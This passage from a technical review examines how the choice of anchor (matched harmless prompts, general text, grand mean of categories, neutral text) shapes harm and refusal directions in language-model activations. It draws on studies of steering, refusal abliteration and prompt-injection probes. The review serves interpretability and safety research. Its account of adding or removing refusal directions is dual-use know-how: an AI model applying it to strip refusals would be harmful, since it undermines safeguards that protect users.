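Full matching shows that the two harms involve the same intent, so removing a common anchor doesn't necessarily lower the cosine. In the third row, the harms haven't changed, but the harmless prompts about violence contain too little fighting, and the cosine falls to 0.45.

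Separate anchors can also bring back a shared component. If one language model writes all the harmless twins in the same cheerful tone, the lack of that tone becomes part of every harm vector and makes the vectors look more alike. Matching by category therefore depends on how well the harmless prompts are written, and they need to be equally good in every category.

### Eleven categories with 100 pairs each

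Park and colleagues applied this design to the 11 categories of CatQA, the taxonomy that Shah and colleagues had measured against Alpaca. They built 100 pairs per category, 20 from each of its five subcategories, and another 100 pairs drawn about evenly from all the categories. They kept only pairs where the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one.

With this filter, harm and refusal always occur together, so the vectors may contain both. But the filter makes refusal rates equal across categories, which prevents the false groupings that unequal rates can produce. Park and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the request, where refusal is weaker.

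Each category's pairs give a vector v_c, and the mixed pairs give a general harm vector v_g. The category residual is what remains of v_c after removing the part that lies along v_g:

residual = v_c − (v_c·u) u, where u = v_g / |v_g|

The residual is perpendicular to the general harm direction, v_g, at the same layer. Anything all the pairs share, such as the cheerful tone of the harmless twins, should mostly end up in v_g and drop out of the residual. A quirk of one category's pairs would remain in the residual.

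To test whether the residuals still represent harm, Park and colleagues added them to the activations of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 100 harmless Alpaca prompts. Using Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion test, they counted how often the answer changed from "No" (harmless) to "Certainly" (harmful). The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller positive effects. The other five, including fraud and malware, had little or no effect.

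A separate test measured how often each residual made a model refuse a harmless request it had previously answered. The table shows how similarly two models ranked the 11 categories, where a score of 1 means the order was the same.

| Pair of models | Rank correlation, harm judgements | Rank correlation, refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.89 | 0.59 |

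Within each model, residuals that raised harm judgements more also tended to cause more refusals, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94. In Qwen, however, the hate residual raised harm judgements by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals on only 1.0 percent of prompts, while the illegal activity residual raised harm judgements by 5.1 points and caused refusals on 7.1 percent.

Park and colleagues conclude that some residuals carry harmfulness, while others mainly represent the category's topic. The residuals with weak effects help support this, because within each model every residual was added at the same length. The hate residual's large effect therefore can't come from length alone. But the test doesn't show how much each residual contributes in ordinary use, because a residual that makes up a tenth of its category's vector is added at the same length as one that makes up half.

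The agreement between the three models is impressive, but it may partly reflect the prompts. If the models were tested on mostly the same pairs, a poorly matched category would have been poorly matched for all of them. A second, independently written set of pairs would show whether the ranking depends on the harms or on this dataset.

### Effects on later layers

A residual that is perpendicular to general harm at one layer can still produce general harm at a later layer, because each layer transforms the activation. Park and colleagues tested this by adding a residual at a single layer and measuring the cosine between the activation and the general harm vector at every later layer. As a control, they added five random directions that were also perpendicular to general harm.

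Most residuals increased the later alignment more than the random directions did. Adding the residual in the middle or later layers usually had the largest effect, and the effect grew with the strength of the addition. So removing the general harm vector at one layer doesn't remove everything the model can later turn into general harm.

Random directions are a weak control here, since they probably don't correspond to anything found in ordinary text. A direction for a harmless contrast, such as cooking minus gardening, would be a better comparison. If it also increased alignment with general harm, we could learn little about harm categories from the result. The tests of harm judgements and refusals had no random controls.

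All three findings held on a second set of 100 Alpaca prompts. The main limitations Park and colleagues list are that they used three models of similar size, one taxonomy and one token position, and identified refusals by looking for fixed phrases. They also used matched pairs throughout, so the study can't show how the residuals would differ with Alpaca as the reference.

### When topic is part of the harm

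Matching prompts by topic treats topic as a nuisance variable, but some topics are part of what makes a request harmful. A request for instructions to synthesize a nerve agent is dangerous even if the person asking is only curious. Any prompt requesting the same synthesis in the same detail would also be harmful, so to write a harmless match, the researcher has to change the topic or make the request vaguer.

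Epidemiologists call a similar problem over-matching. Pearce imagines a study of poverty and death that uses living siblings as controls. Because poverty runs in families, poor people who died would mostly have poor siblings, and the study would find little association between poverty and death. Adjusting for family can correct this bias, but only if some siblings differ in wealth. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, explains that matching reduces statistical power when nearly everyone in a matched set has the same exposure.

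Likewise, a matched harm direction can include only what differs within the pairs. If topic never differs, it gets zero weight, even where it affects how dangerous a request is. One dataset in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* pairs equally harmful examples that differ in whether their content falls under a given policy clause, so a probe that detects only harm can't separate them.

Over-matching may also affect Park and colleagues' ranking. Their adult content example pairs a pornographic screenplay with a romantic one, so the two differ in sexual content, which is the reason for refusing. Their malware example pairs a virus that deletes files with a tool that backs them up, and both are programs that handle files. Perhaps the adult content residual looks more harmful because its pairs leave more of the subject matter in the vector, but one example per category is too little evidence to be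 confident.

Matched harmless prompts remove the topic from the harm direction, which is the aim when studying whether a model distinguishes a burglar from a locksmith. A monitor for dangerous chemistry should probably use a direction that keeps the topic.

### Differences that remain within pairs

Two prompts that differ in intent must differ in some of their words. Ideally, those words vary from pair to pair, so that the incidental differences average out and only the difference in intent recurs. Any other difference that recurs across pairs stays in the vector, however many pairs are used.

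*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives a simple example from image generation. When the prompts for "young" mostly described women and the prompts for "old" mostly described men, steering along the age direction also changed gender.

Harm pairs can also differ in more than harm. In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026), a language model rewrote AdvBench prompts with minimal changes, and a request about a bomb "or other explosive device" became one about a cake "or other dessert device". The two prompts match in grammar but not topic, and the harmless one is odd English. If many of the harmless prompts are odd, the harm direction will partly point from odd text to normal text. Park and colleagues' pairs match topic better, but their harmless prompts often signal good behaviour with words such as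 "healthy", "correctly" and "accurately", so a vector from these pairs may partly measure the absence of reassuring words.

*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) treats intent more carefully. Its 805 prompts come in 115 sets, and within a set the benign, dual-use and malicious versions share the same task, specificity and complexity. A language model checks the intent of each prompt, and the researchers discard sets that still fail after revision. The dual-use versions could help test a harm direction, since they should score between the benign and malicious ones. However, checking intent doesn't rule out a recurring difference in tone between the versions.

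Researchers can check whether a single topic dominates the prompts instead of matching them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* sorted its refused prompts into 18 subject areas and found that the largest, violence and weapons, made up only 12 percent. Politics and law appeared in all 11 kinds of refusal. This makes it less likely that one topic explains a refusal direction, but the check covered only the refused prompts. If the answered prompts had a different mix of topics, the difference in means would include that mismatch.

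A classifier can also learn too little from narrow pairs. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) tests the hypothesis that models trained on minimally edited examples learn only the kinds of feature that the editors changed. If every pair replaces a weapon in the harmful prompt with a food in the harmless one, a classifier could tell them apart just by detecting weapons.

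*PIDS-Bench* (2026) found a related limit in text classifiers that detect prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads). The researchers added up to 419 harmless examples with security-related language to the training data, but adding more examples did not extend the benefit to harmless prompts from other sources.

A monitor also needs ordinary text in its training data, because matched pairs alone don't constrain how a direction scores everyday requests. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) therefore combines matched examples with ordinary text. For certain attacks, the researchers added the same tool output without the injection, and a harmless look-alike with the same position and formatting as the injection. They also kept ordinary moments from the conversations as negatives.

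### The precision of a shorter vector

Matching harmful and harmless prompts removes much of the difference between their average activations, so sampling noise makes up a larger part of what remains. In Wang and colleagues' plots of the activations, harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites fell into similar clusters, while prompts from other datasets formed separate ones. Differences in format can evidently be larger than the difference in harmfulness that matching tries to isolate.

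The earlier formula gives the expected cosine between two estimates of a direction as 1/(1 + k/n), where k is the noise variance divided by the squared length of the true difference. For an unmatched direction in Gemma 2 9B, k was about 0.54. If matching makes the difference a third as long, k rises ninefold to about 4.9. Pairing can offset part of this increase, because a topic that happens to be overrepresented among the harmful prompts is equally overrepresented among their harmless counterparts.

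| Reference | 11 prompts per side | 100 prompts per side |
|---|---|---|
| Unmatched | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Matched, a third as long | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Matched, a third as long, with half the noise | 0.82 | 0.98 |

With 100 pairs, then, a matched category vector should be fairly reliable. Its residual will be less reliable, because removing the general harm vector shortens the category vector again but leaves nearly all the noise. If the residual is a third as long as the category vector, two residuals estimated from separate sets of 100 pairs would have an expected cosine of 0.70, or 0.82 with half the noise.

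Park and colleagues' second set of Alpaca prompts doesn't address this, because it changed the test prompts and not the pairs used to compute the vectors. Recomputing each residual from separate halves of its pairs would measure the noise directly without requiring new prompts.

It is also unclear how well matched directions change behaviour. In a small test on one model with 2 billion parameters, Petrov (2026, *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*) found that directions from unmatched contrasts changed the model's behaviour but those from matched contrasts did not. But Park and colleagues' residuals also came from matched pairs, and some of them had substantial effects in all three models, so matching doesn't always make a direction ineffective.

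## Category averages, neutral text and other anchors

Ordinary and matched prompts both require someone to choose harmless requests. A researcher can avoid that choice by using other anchors, which means subtracting nothing, the average over general text, or the average of the harm categories themselves. One recipe then uses neutral text to find and remove the main kinds of variation unrelated to the concept.

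The experiments on these anchors cover story genres, emotions, sentiment and mathematical concepts. None tested categories of harm, so their results are only a rough guide to how these anchors would affect directions for fraud and violence.

As before, hᵢ is the mean activation for category i. Let t be the mean activation over general text, and let m be the grand mean of the K categories, (h₁ + … + h_K)/K. The unit vectors p₁, p₂ and so on are the directions along which activations on neutral text vary most.

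| Anchor | Vector for category i | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | hᵢ | Where does the category lie relative to an activation of all zeros? |
| General text | hᵢ − t | How does the category differ from text in general? |
| Grand mean | cᵢ = hᵢ − m | How does the category differ from the average category? |
| Grand mean, with neutral variation removed | cᵢ − Σₖ (cᵢ·pₖ) pₖ | How does it differ from the average category, ignoring the ways neutral text varies? |

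### General text as the anchor

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, proposed subtracting the average over a sample of a model's training text. They wanted to steer a model toward whatever a dataset had in common, such as a genre of story, without having to find an opposite for it. They write each activation in the dataset as

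x = αf + b + v

where f is the behaviour of interest, α is its strength, b is an offset that all the model's activations share, and v is whatever is particular to one example. If the v terms are independent and centred on zero, averaging removes them and leaves αf + b. The average over general text is approximately b, so subtracting it leaves αf.

The offset can hide nearly all the differences between categories. In GPT-2 XL, the researchers averaged activations over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories and looked up the words each average most favoured. Without subtraction, the top five were the same for all three genres: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After subtracting the general average, fantasy gave "enchanted" and "mystical", and sports gave "victorious" and "triumph". The cosine between raw category means is therefore a poor measure of how similar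 the categories are.

Subtracting the general average, or centring, also improved steering. Jorgensen and colleagues took the average activation over worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and added it to GPT-J while the model attempted the task without examples. Centring raised accuracy over six tasks at one layer from 29.2 to 45.7 percent, with most of the gain coming from two tasks, naming capitals and translating English to French. It didn't help at every layer, and the size of the offset at a layer didn't seem to predict how much centring would help there.

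The assumption that the dataset differs from general text only in the behaviour does not hold for harmful prompts, which are short requests that a chat model reads inside a template. hᵢ − t therefore also contains the difference between a request and, say, a news article, and every harm vector would share that difference. General text would probably inflate the cosines between harms more than Alpaca does, because Alpaca also consists of requests.

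### The average of the categories

Subtracting the grand mean removes everything that is equally present in all the categories. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, applied this to emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, 12 per emotion on each of 100 topics. The researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onward, then averaged over each emotion's stories and subtracted the mean across emotions.

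The design achieves some of what matching would. Every topic occurs equally often under every emotion, so topics contribute about equally to all 171 averages and mostly cancel. A harm study could do the same by writing each scenario, such as a dispute with a landlord, once for every category of harm. Some combinations would be contrived, but the categories would differ less in subject matter than they do in existing datasets.

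The resulting vectors were arranged sensibly, with fear close to anxiety and a negative cosine similarity between joy and sadness. The direction that accounted for the most variance, about 26 percent, ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of the emotions' pleasantness.

Centring also seems to help steering. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) compared grand-mean vectors with ordinary difference-in-means vectors on AxBench, a steering benchmark that covers concepts from many subjects. The grand-mean vectors scored higher in all three models tested.

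The same study confirms that centring can leave a confound in place. For ten AxBench concepts, the researchers built one dataset with a natural mix of topics and another in which about 90 percent of the examples came from one group of topics. With the skewed data, the grand-mean vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Deleting the topic direction by hand raised the score to 0.583. The method that Xenos and colleagues recommend keeps only the directions along which the target concept varies more than the other concepts do. It scored 0.543 without topic labels.

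Centring harm vectors also removes any intent that the harms share, as the algebra showed. In the earlier example, the invented means were (1, 3, 0) for fraud and (1, 0, 3) for violence, where the coordinates represent harmful intent, money and fighting. Their grand mean is (1, 1.5, 1.5), so the centred fraud vector is (0, 1.5, −1.5), which has no intent component. A fraud request at (1, 3, 0) and a lawful banking question at (0, 3, 0) both score 4.5 on this vector, so it can separate fraud from violence but not from lawful banking.

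### Five constructions for mathematical concepts

Gangloff made the most direct comparison of anchors, using 136 mathematical concepts such as groups and metric spaces. A language model wrote up to 90 short texts about each concept, and the concept's mean came from the activations at the last token of each text. Gangloff then built the vectors in five ways:

- subtracting the mean of non-mathematical texts on subjects like cooking and law
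- subtracting the mean of generic mathematical texts
- subtracting the generic mathematical mean and removing the direction from non-mathematical to mathematical text
- subtracting the generic mathematical mean and removing the ten directions along which all the texts varied most
- subtracting the grand mean of the concepts.

The table gives results for a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. Separation is the AUROC for telling texts about one concept from texts about the others. The last two columns show how texts about a narrow concept, such as abelian groups, score on the vector for the broader concept it belongs to and on the vector for an unrelated concept. On each vector, texts about that vector's own concept score 1.

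| Construction | Mean cosine | Separation | Score on broader concept | Score on unrelated concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-mathematical baseline | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Generic mathematical baseline | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Generic baseline, mathematics direction removed | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Generic baseline, ten main directions removed | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
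| Grand mean | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.76 | −0.03 |

In all four models, centring lowered the mean cosine to between −0.01 and 0. The range before centring was 0.68 to 0.84, as mentioned earlier, though the highest value in the detailed results is 0.82. Separation rose from 0.63–0.67 with the generic baseline to 0.73–0.77 with the grand mean.

The vectors in the fourth row have a mean cosine of 0.78, higher than with the plain generic baseline, yet they separate the concepts almost as well as the centred vectors do. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the two constructions tied at 0.74. So a high mean cosine doesn't show that the vectors have lost what distinguishes the concepts. Removing the main directions of variation probably removes noise from each vector but leaves the offset between the generic texts and all the concepts, which keeps the cosines high.

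A better anchor also can't add information that the averages lack. Simple word statistics from the texts separated the concepts at 0.98, well above any of the five constructions. The centred vectors showed which concepts are close to each other, but not which of two concepts includes the other. Texts about a concept scored no higher on the broader concepts that include it than on unrelated concepts at the same distance.

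To capture membership, Gangloff changed the texts, the token position and the reference together. The new vectors came from activations at the name of the object x in questions of the form "Is x a c?". Each was the average for objects in the category c minus the average for objects outside it. On these questions, the new vectors distinguished members from non-members with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.89, compared with 0.44 to 0.52 for the centred concept vectors. Because all three things changed, the improvement can't be attributed to the reference alone. But it seems fairly clear that a vector that separates fraud from other harms needn't separate fraudulent requests from lawful ones, and that a researcher who wants the second has to include lawful requests in the reference.

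Centring made steering more specific as well as weaker. With the generic baseline, adding a broad concept's vector while the 32-billion-parameter model wrote about a narrower concept raised the broad concept's score by 0.27 standard deviations and the narrower concept's by 0.23. With the grand mean, the increases were 0.20 and 0.05. In the smaller model, switching to the grand mean reduced the effect on the broad concept from 0.28 to 0.05.

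The numbers for rings and metric spaces might not hold for harms such as fraud and violence. In particular, the shared component here was only a style of writing, while the shared component of harm vectors might include harm.

### Negative cosines by construction

Centred vectors add up to zero. For K vectors of equal length L, the squared length of the sum is KL² + K(K − 1)L² × (mean cosine), and setting this to zero gives the mean cosine of −1/(K − 1) mentioned earlier. For 136 concepts this is about −0.007, which matches the values Gangloff reports. Centring alone therefore explains the near-zero mean cosine, and the study's evidence about mathematics comes from the separation scores and the gap between related and unrelated concepts.

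If the lengths differ, the constraint applies to an average that gives more weight to pairs of long vectors. One category far from the rest can then have strongly negative cosines with all of them, while the others look similar to each other.

The forced average cosine is −0.10 for the 11 broad categories of CatQA, so two of those harms with a centred cosine of 0 would be slightly more alike than the average pair. For 171 emotions it is only −0.006, so this constraint can't explain a clearly negative cosine between joy and sadness. Even then, the negative cosine means only that the two emotions lie on opposite sides of the average emotion. Measured from a list of office supplies instead, joy and sadness might well look alike, since both are emotions.

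### Dependence on the list of categories

The grand mean moves whenever someone adds, drops or splits a category. Suppose fraud, violence and privacy violation have the invented means (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Now suppose someone splits fraud into phishing, fake invoices and investment scams, each with the old fraud mean.

| List of categories | Fraud–violence cosine | Violence–privacy cosine | Length of the fraud vector |
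|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, violence, privacy | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.82 |
| Three kinds of fraud, violence, privacy | −0.72 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

The model and the prompts for violence and privacy are the same in both rows. Splitting fraud into subcategories moves the grand mean toward fraud, so the violence and privacy directions now share a component pointing away from fraud. Averaging the subcategories within each broad category first would undo the change, but the researcher still has to decide what counts as a broad category.

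Something similar happens with real emotions. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the emotion study on Gemma 2 27B with new stories generated from the same prompts. The direction with the second-largest variance correlated at 0.67 with people's ratings of arousal (how intense or activated an emotion is), which covered 45 of the 171 emotions. When Hollowell recomputed the main directions from those 45 emotions alone, the arousal axis no longer matched the second direction. The pleasantness axis was more stable.

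The length of a centred vector also depends on the list, because it measures distance from the list's average. In Gemma, the shortest vectors belonged to mild negative emotions such as "troubled", "upset" and "bitter", and the longest included "playful", "kind" and "hysterical". The list leans toward negative emotions. Based on human ratings, 101 of the 161 rated emotions should fall on the negative side of the model's pleasantness axis. Mild negative emotions may therefore have short vectors because they are close to the list's average. Likewise, a short vector for phishing would mean that phishing is typical of the harms in the taxonomy, not that the model represents it as mild.

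Xenos and colleagues tested their full method with 0 to 50 other concepts. Adding 5 to 10 gave most of the improvement, 20 did about as well as 10, and 50 did worse. But they drew these concepts at random from a large pool. Harm categories in a taxonomy are all related, so including more of them in a study wouldn't necessarily make the average more neutral.

### Neutral text and the line between opposites

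Neutral text seems like a natural zero point, especially for a concept with two ends. If positive and negative sentiment lie at opposite ends of a line, we might expect neutral sentences to lie in the middle.

Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues checked this in *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (2026), using sentences that people had rated for sentiment. The sentences came from literature, Facebook posts and a mixed collection that includes news and letters. They used a model that turns a sentence into a single vector, rather than the activations of a chat model. In each collection, they counted sentences at least one standard deviation above the mean rating as positive, those at least one below as negative, and the rest as neutral.

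The neutral average lay to one side of the line between the positive and negative averages, so the three formed a triangle. To measure how far off the line it was, let n be the vector from the negative average to the neutral one, and let u be the unit vector from the negative average to the positive one. The part of n that lies off the line is

n − (n·u) u

Lyngbaek and colleagues conclude that neutral sentences have content of their own beyond a lack of sentiment.

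That content would affect any vector with neutral text as its anchor. Put the positive average at (1, 0), the negative average at (−1, 0) and the neutral average at (0, b). The positive and negative vectors are then (1, −b) and (−1, −b), and the cosine between them is

(b² − 1) / (b² + 1)

When b = 0, the cosine is −1 and the two look like opposites. When b = 1, it is 0 and they look unrelated, and when b = 2, it is 0.6 and they look alike. The sentiments themselves are the same in all three cases. A harm direction computed against encyclopedia text could go wrong in the same way, because encyclopedia articles differ from requests in many ways besides harmfulness.

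### Projecting out neutral variation

Sofroniew and colleagues used neutral text differently. After subtracting the grand mean, they found that unrelated features could still influence the scores. They therefore ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and took the directions along which the activations varied most, enough to account for half the variance. They then removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along these directions. The reasoning is that a direction along which unemotional text varies a lot probably represents something other than emotion.

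This operation removes directions instead of subtracting a point, so moving the anchor along a removed direction p₁ no longer changes the result. Ordinary requests differ in length, politeness and type of task. If AdvBench and Alpaca differ in the same ways, removing the main directions of variation among ordinary requests should make harm vectors from different safe sets more alike. This would be easy to test. The projection doesn't remove differences in other directions, such as a peculiarity shared by every Alpaca prompt and the requests used for the projection.

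The projection can remove part of the concept. For example, if neutral text varies mainly in how much it concerns money, removing that direction reduces the centred fraud vector from earlier, (0, 1.5, −1.5), to (0, 0, −1.5), which represents only an absence of fighting.

For emotions, the step seems to have made a modest difference. Sofroniew and colleagues say it reduced fluctuations from token to token, but that their qualitative findings hold without it. In Hollowell's replication, it removed 18 percent of the variance among the emotion vectors.

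van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, used a variant on two smaller open models. They projected out the main directions of 40 neutral stories without first subtracting the grand mean of the emotions. Their main analysis finds the directions of greatest variance among the vectors, and that calculation normally subtracts the mean itself, so the omission shouldn't affect it. Cosines between the vectors would be affected, because any offset outside the removed directions is still there.

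They also found that the results depend on the stories used. Both models processed two sets of stories, one written by each model. With stories by Apertus, the correlation between the second main direction and human ratings of arousal never exceeded 0.21. With stories by Gemma, it reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma. The method was the same each time, so two studies that both report using "grand mean with neutral projection" may still get different results because their texts differ.

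### Removing a shared direction from emotional speech

If a shared component makes several vectors too similar, the obvious remedy is to remove it. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, tried this on Moshi, a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. For each of four emotions, Kuli subtracted the average activation on neutral recordings from the average on emotional ones, using the same ten speakers for both. Adding the anger or surprise vector mostly made the model sound happy. The anger, happiness and surprise vectors had cosines of 0.89 to 0.94 with a single shared direction, while the sadness vector's was only about 0.25.

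Kuli then removed half or all of each vector's component along the shared direction, rescaled the remainder to the original strength, and steered again. A separate classifier scored the speech, and the table shows the average probability it assigned to the requested emotion.

| Requested emotion | Full vector | Half the shared component removed | All of it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.184 | 0.288 | 0.016 |
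| Happiness | 0.503 | 0.510 | 0.205 |
| Sadness | 0.647 | 0.644 | 0.701 |
| Surprise | 0.139 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

Removing half of the shared component improved anger, which scored higher than happiness for the first time, and made the speech easier to understand. It barely changed happiness or sadness, and it made surprise worse. Removing the whole component made anger and surprise almost impossible to produce.

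Kuli concludes that the shared direction carries part of what makes angry speech sound angry. That is plausible, since anger, happiness and surprise are all more energetic than neutral speech. But noise could also explain some of the failure. A vector with a cosine of 0.89 to 0.94 with the shared direction keeps only 34 to 46 percent of its length after the removal, and scaling the remainder back up also scales up its errors. Either way, removing everything that harm vectors share could leave vectors that no longer do anything, and this wouldn't show that the categories aren't distinct.

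Kuli also tested how much the shared speakers contributed to the cosines between emotions. When the two directions in each comparison were computed from different speakers, the cosines fell by roughly a third. The neutral recordings then also came from different speakers, so this test resembles the earlier suggestion to give each harm category its own portion of the safe set.

Kuli takes the drop to mean that about a third of the apparent similarity came from the voices instead of the emotions. The shared voices clearly raised the cosines, but the emotions may still be nearly as alike as they first appeared. With different speakers, two directions for anger had a cosine of only 0.65, compared with 0.60 between anger and surprise. If two directions for surprise would also have a cosine of about 0.65, correcting for this noise gives a cosine between anger and surprise of 0.60/0.65, or about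 0.92. A harm study that splits its prompts should likewise report the cosine between directions for the same category from different splits, because a cosine of 0.6 between fraud and theft indicates much more similarity when the same-category cosines are 0.65 than when they are 1.

Removing a shared direction also differs from subtracting the grand mean. Subtraction takes the same vector from every category and gives the same result whatever the original anchor, whereas removal takes a different amount from each category, along a direction that depends on the anchor. In the earlier example with fraud at (4, 1, 0), theft at (4, 0, 1) and violence at (4, −1, −1), an anchor at (4, 2, 0) gives a general harm direction along the second coordinate. Removing that direction reduces the fraud vector to zero, but subtracting the grand mean would have left (0, 1, 0). With the anchor at (0, 0, 0), the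 general harm direction lies along the first coordinate, and the two operations give the same result.

A study can avoid choosing between the shared part and the differences by reporting both. For any anchor s,

hᵢ − s = (hᵢ − m) + (m − s)

The first part describes how a harm differs from the other harms and doesn't depend on s. The second is the general harm direction, which contains all the uncertainty about the safe set, so only this part needs recomputing if the safe set changes.

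### What each anchor can support

Subtracting the same anchor from every category mean leaves the distances between the means unchanged, so those distances don't help in choosing an anchor. Directions and cosines change with the anchor, so the choice depends on the claim they are meant to support.

| Anchor | What it cancels | What it keeps | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Nothing | The offset common to all activations, and everything else | Almost none about the direction of a harm or the cosine between two harms |
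| General text | The offset common to all activations | Harm, topic, wording, and the fact that the text is a request | Harmful requests differ from text in general |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | What harmful and everyday requests share | Harm, topic, wording and usually refusal | The direction separates harmful requests from everyday ones in a tested setting |
| Matched harmless prompts | Topic and wording that the pairs share | Intent, any recurring difference within pairs, and refusal unless it is balanced | The model distinguishes harmful requests from lawful ones on the same subject |
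| Neutral text | What harmful requests and neutral text share | Harm, tone, and whatever is peculiar to the neutral text | Harmful requests differ from that kind of neutral text |
| Grand mean of the harms | Whatever is equally present in every category, including shared harm | Differences in kind of harm, topic, wording and refusal rate | Some harms are more alike than others, relative to the categories listed |
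| Grand mean with neutral variation removed | The same, plus the main directions in which neutral text varies | Differences that lie outside those directions | The same comparison, with less influence from ordinary variation, if the removed directions don't contain harm |
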